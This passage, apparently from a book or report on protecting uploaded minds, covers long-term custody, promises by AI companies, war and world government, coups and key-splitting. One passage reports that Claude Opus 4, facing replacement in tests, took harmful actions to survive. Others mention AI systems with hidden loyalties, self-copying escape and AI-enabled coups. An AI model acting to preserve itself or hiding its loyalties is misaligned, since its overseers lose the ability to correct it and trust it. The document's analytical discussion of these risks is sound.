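
Engineers who bury radioactive waste also have to protect people who cannot hold them to account, since many have not been born. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) sets the rules for burying low-level waste, the less dangerous kind. The state or federal government must own the site and, after the operator leaves, control access, monitor the area and carry out small repairs. But these controls "may not be relied upon for more than 100 years".

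The designers have to make the site safe enough without guards, although guards may still be there in year 300. This is not a prediction that the government will fall within a century.

Most radioactive waste becomes much less dangerous as it decays. Caesium-137, a common component, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a tenth is left after 100 years and about one part in 100,000 after 500. Waste that will be fairly harmless within a century needs no special barrier against people who might dig it up. If it will stay dangerous for longer, the operator has to bury it deeper or put it under a barrier, such as a concrete cover, that should last 500 years. The more radioactive kinds must also be in a solid form or container that will hold together for 300 years. Waste that would still be too dangerous after 500 years generally can't be buried near the surface and has to go into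 a repository deep underground.

The rules also require a private operator to guarantee the cost of closing the site before it buries anything. Pledging its own assets is not enough. It needs something like a trust fund, a cash deposit or a bank's letter of credit, so that the money will still be there if the company is gone. Under a similar rule, the people at Chatsworth might not have had to depend on what Nelson had in the bank.

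If the designers of Hanna's vault had to follow the 100-year rule, they could use guards for the first century but would then have to assume that anyone might walk in. This is a strong argument for something like Christiano's secure home, which would serve the same purpose as the concrete cover.

The comparison fails in two ways, though. Waste becomes less dangerous as it decays, so a barrier that lasts 500 years can be enough, but Hanna would be as vulnerable after 500 years as on the first day, and the code protecting her might by then be easy to break. The rules are also designed to protect an "inadvertent intruder", such as a farmer or builder who doesn't know what is under the ground, whereas someone who broke into Hanna's vault would probably know what was in it and want it.

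### Promises to retired AI models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made a long-term promise about stored software that might conceivably have interests. The company regularly retires old models when it releases new ones. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Keeping a model's weights allows the company to run it again.

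Preserving weights does not require assuming that the models are conscious. Anthropic gives four reasons for it, the most speculative being that models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences. The others are that some users are attached to old models, researchers can still learn from them, and models facing replacement have sometimes behaved badly in tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but it took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. A model that expects to be stored might be less likely to act harmfully than one that expects to be erased.

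Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it and to record the answers, though it did not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to complete the whole process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model, and developers can request access. In its interview the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff post the essays unedited but can refuse to publish one. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for later models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number.

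In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Mowshowitz called these commitments better than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he also wanted practical ways to keep old models accessible. The essay *Model weight preservation* is more doubtful. It welcomes the promise as a precedent but argues that the case for a direct benefit to the models is weaker than it first seems.

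This promise alone would leave out much of what Hanna needs. It covers storing her but not running her, so the company could keep its word and never start her again, which would still be loss. It doesn't limit copying or editing her, so it doesn't protect her from capture. It may also end when the company does, just when a liquidator might be looking for assets to sell. Anthropic calls the promise a small, low-cost first step and never presented it as a full guarantee.

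Anthropic may also have good reasons to break its promise to preserve model weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a model that turns out to be dangerously good at a task such as designing biological weapons. He argues that if the danger were severe enough, Anthropic should destroy the weights despite its promise, because a thief might steal them or the AI might escape by copying itself. Many people would agree. But if Hanna's ministry came to see uploads as a threat, it would make the same argument, and she would want somebody other than the ministry to decide whether the argument was correct.

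### Who can enforce the promise

Anthropic made the promise on its own and could withdraw it the same way. It has already withdrawn a more important promise, one meant to protect the public. From 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, less than two and a half years after making it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

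The promise about weights won't necessarily go the same way, because storing some files costs very little, whereas a company that pauses could lose its place in the market. The promise would be in danger if it became expensive to keep, for example because rivals or criminals kept trying to steal old models and the company had to guard them all. Hanna's position is worse than a stored model's because she also wants to be run, which costs money every day.

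A human customer can sometimes sue a company for breaking a promise. An AI model cannot, and some American states have passed laws to prevent it from gaining that right. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 prohibited granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. States like these would probably have to change their laws before adopting Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and sue. A court would also have to decide whether Hanna, whose mind came from a human brain, counted as an artificial intelligence.

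Every American state punishes cruelty to animals, though they are not legal persons, and prosecutors bring the cases. A legislature could protect digital minds in the same way, without making them legal persons or letting them sue. Digital minds would then depend on officials to find out about the cruelty and care enough to act.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, proposed going further by declaring AI systems nonsentient by law. That may well be true of present systems, but Parliament also wrote its view of a disputed question into a statute in 1547, and the beneficiaries could not contest it. If researchers later found good evidence that some AI system could suffer, officials in a state with such a law might have to persuade the legislature to change it before they could help.

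## One world authority or several rival protectors

If no court in Hanna's republic will enforce the government's promises to her, a rival state could offer her refuge. The republic might treat her better for fear of losing her and her taxes. But a rival could also invade and seize her files. A single world authority would end wars between states, but Hanna would have nowhere to go if it turned against her.

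### Why a growing state invites attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so two sensible governments should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail. A government may hide its plans or exaggerate its willingness to fight, so neither side knows what the other would accept. Or one government may stand to gain later by breaking the settlement, a commitment problem like the one between Hanna and her republic.

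This happens when the balance of power is about to shift. Suppose the republic and a neighbour both claim a gas field that will yield 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side 100, and the winner would keep the field. The republic has an even chance of winning today, but it is copying digital soldiers so fast that its chance will be 90 percent next year.

If the neighbour attacks now, it can expect half of 1,000, less the 100 that the war costs, which leaves 400. If it waits a year, it will have only a 10 percent chance of winning the remaining 900. That chance is worth 90, which is less than the war would cost, so the neighbour would have to accept any terms. The republic could offer it the whole first year's income of 100, but nothing would make the republic keep sharing after that. The neighbour therefore attacks, because 400 is more than 100, although an equal split for ten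 years would have given each side 500.

In Fearon's general version, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, for ever. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c, and both states value a gain one period away at a fraction δ of the same gain today. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². For example, if δ is 0.9 and both p₁ and c are 0.5, the declining state attacks if the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase to 60 percent, but not if it is about to increase to 56 percent.

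The neighbour in this model fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept later. It knows exactly how strong the republic is and does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who feared the growth of Russian power. He thinks this fear made them much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War on its own.

Digital minds could make such shifts much faster. A country needs about twenty years to raise and train a human soldier, but a state with spare hardware could copy a trained digital one in an afternoon. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of a rival attacking before any state succeeds. Hanna may never fight, but if she shares a data centre with soldiers or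 weapons engineers, an enemy has a reason to bomb or capture it.

The danger is even greater if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose each side would win 60 percent of the time by attacking first and 40 percent of the time by waiting. In Fearon's model, a stable peace is then possible only if the two sides' combined costs of war exceed 20 percent of the value of what they are fighting over. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time may not restrain them, because the loser may not survive to retaliate. A software attack that disabled the guards and copied every file within minutes could give the attacker such an advantage. It could also lower the costs of war, since the attacker would get the hardware undamaged.

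A rising state can sometimes prevent an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains. The republic could hand over some of its computers or agree to limit how many soldiers it copies. It could not decently hand over the soldiers, because that would be capture. Concessions can also help a rival demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, largely because the Finns thought he would use them in this way. A data centre is both a prize and a source of military power, so a rival that received one might make a further demand that was harder to refuse. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over sources of future power.

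### Whether settling space could end conquest

Under defence dominance, holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it, so conquest would no longer be worthwhile. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay on lasting effects that widespread settlement of other stars might make this condition permanent, because an attacker would have to cross light years to reach a defender with a whole star's energy. If that made every star system safe from conquest, the initial owners could keep their systems indefinitely, whether they had arrived first or bought them at auction. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after a burst of rapid AI progress. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

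He also says that defenders have never kept such an advantage for long, which he gives as a reason for doubt. Castles and trenches protected people until somebody invented a way past them. To last, defence dominance would have to survive every later invention.

The years before settlement could be especially dangerous. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, warns that one country or company could use the solar system's unclaimed resources to turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. The sun gives out roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Like the republic's neighbour, a rival that saw another state about to claim that energy would have a strong reason to attack while it still could.

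Even perfect defence of territory would not protect a digital mind's files from theft. A spy could transmit a copy of Hanna to another star, where her captor would be as safe from invasion as her friends are. A military coalition was able to free Kuwait within seven months of Iraq's invasion because attack was possible, but nobody could rescue a mind from a star system that no army could enter. Defence dominance would therefore make capture by conquest rarer but prolong captivity that began in any other way.

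### A world government that turns hostile

A world authority would remove the neighbours that might attack. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan argues that this would also remove one of the main checks on tyranny.

Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have been short-lived largely by accident rather than by nature. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure in power even while they were starving millions of people. Their successors relaxed the system because they no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to it.

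Contact with richer, freer countries weakened the faith of officials in totalitarian regimes, but a regime that cut off contact fell behind in science and industry, and foreigners could eventually overpower it. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem because there would be no other countries, so it could stagnate for centuries. A handful of totalitarian states, like the three in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be stable, as long as none of them broke up and produced a free country to compare with the rest.

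Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. He lowers the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall in that time, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He admits that the figures involve guesswork, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on whether many countries survive.

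Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might guard against tyranny better than the present system. He added that one country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the others, in which case keeping many countries now would not prevent a world government later. Caplan replied that nobody could keep such a breakthrough secret for long enough. But MacAskill and Karnofsky both think that if AI can speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a decisive one, which makes Caplan's reply look weaker.

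Keeping the world divided is also dangerous. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, responds to warnings about the risks of government by pointing to the risks of anarchy. War between rival protectors could destroy millions of digital minds that a world authority would have kept safe. A would-be world tyrant would also face great obstacles. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no totalitarian state has come close to securing lasting control of the world, though it suggests that new technology might soon make that possible.

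The choice depends on both how often a protector would turn cruel and how long the cruelty would last. If each rival protector has a 5 percent chance of turning cruel in a given century, and neighbours or rebels end the cruelty after 50 years, a mind can expect 2.5 years of cruelty per century of protection. If a cruel world authority would last a million years, its chance of turning cruel would have to be only 1 in 400,000 per century to give the same average. Anyone who believes that AI could keep an institution to its purpose for that long should therefore require a much lower risk of cruelty from a world authority than from an ordinary state. Someone who doubts this can accept a higher risk, because they would also expect a cruel world authority to fall sooner.

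### Coups and divided powers

A world authority could also change hands without changing its constitution. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help a small group seize power. According to MacAskill's summary for Forethought, the report identifies three dangers. Developers could build AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of an institution. AI systems might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. And a small group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

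Any of these could put Hanna under someone else's control overnight. If the AI guards at her data centre obeyed the head of the ministry personally, he could order them to open the vault, and there would be no human guards to refuse. If the AI guards were secretly loyal to someone, inspectors might approve them for years before that person gave the order.

MacAskill recommends requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing it thoroughly, and denying unlimited access even to senior executives. He also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and having several branches of government oversee it. For digital minds, the equivalent would be to have different people run the computers, hold the keys and command the guards, so that a plotter would need to win over all three groups.

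Dividing power among several groups protects digital minds only if the groups are independent. Three suppliers that all build on the same underlying AI might pass on the same hidden flaw. Independence is harder to achieve within a world authority, because every branch answers to one constitution and probably one budget, whereas rival states have separate armies and a reason to expose each other's plots. MacAskill sees a strong risk that a single project to build advanced AI would become too powerful, and he would balance control of it among several democracies or put it under a fully global body.

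He also suggests that new global institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones after five years. An expiry date would give people a regular chance to end a world authority that had gone wrong, but only if the authority obeyed it. The length of the term would also have to account for fast minds, since 20 calendar years is 20,000 years to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. MacAskill mentions measuring the term by the amount of computing done. Hanna would still not want the ban on copying her to expire with the authority that enforced it.

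### The Dutch population register

A hostile authority is most dangerous if it inherits good records and skilled staff. In the 1930s the Netherlands built a register to follow each resident "from cradle to grave". H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, expected it to simplify local administration and help social research. Young's *Administration II* quotes a 1936 passage in which Methorst and his colleague J. L. Lentz wrote that such records might become complete enough to form "a paper human who represents the natural human".

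Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson 2001) recounts that Lentz had succeeded Methorst as head of population registration, and that by early 1941 he had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. Those registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities find people and deport them to the death camps. The death rate among Jews was 73 percent in the Netherlands, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

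Historians disagree about how much of that difference the register explains. Seltzer and Anderson consider it critical, and cite the historian Bob Moore and a senior German occupation official who thought the same. They add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, probably because more of them had avoided registering. But people who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to hide. Other historians give more weight to the shortage of hiding places and to the harsh civilian administration that the Nazis set up in the Netherlands, whereas the German army governed Belgium. They also point out that survival varied widely between Dutch towns, although all of them kept registers. A preliminary review by a member of the Dutch statistics office's staff found its leaders and employees blameless.

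The register didn't cause the persecution, and these explanations can all be partly true. But people had built it for harmless purposes, and it made mass murder easier, even if it accounted for only some of the deaths. Records can also outlast several governments. The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda used a colonial registration system that had survived independence and a reversal in which ethnic group the state favoured.

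In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson examined, the people who ran such systems seemed to be motivated more by professional zeal and the hope of advancing a career or an office than by ideology, patriotism or fear. Hanna's technicians might likewise serve a new regime because it offered them a bigger budget and an interesting problem. Confidentiality laws were little help in a crisis. The United States set aside the legal protection of census data in both world wars. In the second, the director of the census was willing to ignore the rules to help the military check on Japanese Americans even before the law removing that protection had passed.

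*The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) describes how Dutch agencies that had registered Jews on the occupier's orders later had to destroy or conceal the data. A hostile ministry could likewise copy Hanna a thousand times and erase the logs.

A world authority that searched every powerful computer for stolen minds would have to keep a complete register of digital minds, so if it turned hostile, it would already know where all of them were. Rival protectors would keep separate registers, so a conqueror would get only one register at a time. An enemy who obtained Hanna's file would have Hanna herself, and not only her location as he would from a register.

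After the war the Dutch removed religion from the register, and they now deliberately keep it decentralised. Seltzer and Anderson call not collecting dangerous data the ultimate safeguard. Hanna's keepers have to hold her file, but they can avoid keeping a list that shows which encrypted file is hers. In one survey on a sensitive subject, researchers stored the answers and names separately and kept the file linking them in a foreign country, where domestic courts could not reach it.

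### Splitting a key among five custodians

Hanna's keepers could divide access to her in a similar way. Suppose five independent custodians look after her while she is paused. Over a century, each has a 5 percent chance of losing what it holds and a 5 percent chance of letting an enemy copy it. If each holds a full copy of Hanna, she is lost only if all five lose theirs, and the chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But an enemy needs only one copy, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

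They can reduce the risk of capture by encrypting her and dividing the key into five shares, any three of which are enough to recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. Hanna draws the curve y = 7 + 2x + 3x² and gives each custodian one point on it. The first gets 12, the second 23, the third 40, the fourth 63 and the fifth 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out the key, which is where the curve crosses the vertical axis. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two custodians can't tell which key is right, because they can draw a curve through their points for every possible key. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

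Everyone can now store the encrypted file, and only the shares need guarding. Hanna is lost if at least three custodians lose their shares, and captured if at least three let an enemy copy theirs. Each outcome has a probability of about 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or roughly 0.1 percent. Other thresholds give a different balance between the risks of loss and capture.

| Shares needed to recover the key | Chance of loss | Chance of capture |
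| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one (as safe as five full copies) | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Any two | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any four | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| All five | 23% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three shares would probably be the best compromise for most people, since it makes capture about 200 times less likely than keeping five full copies does and keeps the risk of loss very small. Someone who fears capture much more than loss might require four.

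The custodians would have to replace all five shares regularly, because a thief could otherwise collect the three he needs by stealing one per century. The new shares would be points on a new curve that crosses the axis at the same place, and old shares would be useless in combination with them. If the custodians did this every century and replaced any custodian that failed, the chance of capture would be about 1.2 percent over 1,000 years and 69 percent over 100,000 years. These figures assume that nobody breaks the code itself.

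This arrangement suits paused minds much better than running ones. To wake Hanna, three custodians must combine their shares and decrypt her on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy her. If each waking carried a 1 percent risk that an enemy would copy her, the risk over twenty wakings would be 18 percent. Encryption that protects a mind while it runs would avoid this, but it is still far too slow. The five custodians would therefore offer a mind that wanted to keep running little beyond a safe backup.

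The calculation also assumes that the custodians fail independently. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each century that one war, or one ideology hostile to uploads, takes over all five. The chance of capture is then about 2.1 percent, nearly twenty times higher than if they failed independently. Adding more custodians under the same threat would barely reduce it.

Five custodians under one world government may be little better than one, because a single law could require all of them to surrender their shares. Custodians in rival countries are much harder to coerce together. But rivals may also refuse to cooperate when Hanna needs them, and if war cut off three of the five, nobody could wake her until it ended. Someone who thinks loss is better than capture still has good reason to prefer custodians in rival countries.

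### Leaving and inspecting

Rival protectors also let people leave one for another. Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic counts this among the clearest benefits of having many countries, because governments that want to keep people and capital have a reason to treat them well. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same point about people who "vote with their feet", which they could not do under a single world government.

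A country has a reason to treat a human engineer well, because it loses her if she emigrates. The republic would have no such reason with Hanna, an upload. She could send her file abroad in minutes, but the republic could keep a copy and put it to work. One Hanna would be free, and the other would be the captive of a government that knew she had tried to leave. A right to leave therefore needs some way to stop the old protector from keeping a copy of her, such as the secure homes that Christiano proposed.

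Hanna would also need a country willing to take her and money for hardware there. Communist governments made it very hard for their citizens to travel abroad, and a hostile protector could stop Hanna by unplugging a cable or pausing her. The right to leave would be most useful if she exercised it early, by leaving an encrypted backup with foreign custodians while relations were still good. If the republic later turned hostile, the backup would not free the Hanna running there, but it would keep the republic from destroying her completely.

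Rival protectors could also inspect each other. Two states might agree not to run digital minds against the minds' will, and to let each other's officials check. MacAskill's idea of treaties enforced by AI might help, but he says verifying and enforcing an international agreement on rights for AI systems would be very difficult.

Large operations would be the easiest to catch. Running a million captive minds takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and foreign inspectors could count the chips and read the meters. They could not find one copy of Hanna on a drive in somebody's desk, or prove that no such drive existed. Inspectors who could read the files might find more, but each of them could also steal her. It would be safer to let them monitor only the hardware.

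Inspection would do less to prevent war. In Fearon's account of shifting power, the two sides fight even though each knows exactly how strong the other is and will become. Knowing that the republic had copied 100,000 soldiers would give its neighbour no reason to trust it next year. Inspectors could still help by checking that the republic kept to an agreed limit, if the neighbour could respond to a violation before the new soldiers were ready. Since the republic could copy soldiers in an afternoon, the limit would have to apply to the hardware, which takes much longer to build.

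### Deletion on a trigger

If everything else failed, Hanna might want her custodians to delete her before an enemy could take her. She could choose the condition in advance, such as an invasion or the repeal of the ban on copying. At least three custodians would then destroy their shares, leaving at most two, which is too few to recover the key.

The order to delete Hanna would have to come early enough. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register, but they destroyed only part of it, and the deportations had been under way since the previous summer. Similarly, deleting Hanna would not affect copies that had already been stolen. But the earlier the custodians act, the less certain they can be that the danger is real.

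A false alarm would kill her without preventing a capture. Suppose her chance of capture is 0.01 percent a year and the trigger would prevent nine captures in ten, but it also has a 0.1 percent chance each year of going off by mistake. A mistaken deletion would then be about eleven times as likely as a prevented capture, and the chance of one within 1,000 years would be 63 percent. Even people who dread capture might not accept that risk.

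Requiring three of five custodians to agree would help. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of a mistaken alarm in a given year, the chance that at least three did so in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000. But one convincing false report could fool all of them. An enemy who wanted Hanna, a paused mind, dead would only have to fake an invasion, and a ministry that was tired of paying for her could get the same result by briefly repealing the law. Hanna also could not change her instructions while paused. She might have written "if the republic falls" at 81, without imagining that a kinder state would peacefully absorb it 3,000 years later.

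Hanna would do better to have most triggers lead to reversible actions. On a first warning, the custodians could move their shares to safer countries and refuse to combine them for fifty years. If an enemy had already stolen two shares, the remaining three custodians could issue a new set and make the stolen ones worthless. This would protect her as well as deletion would, and leave her alive. She could then reserve deletion for cases where an enemy was about to take a third share and the custodians had no time to issue new ones.
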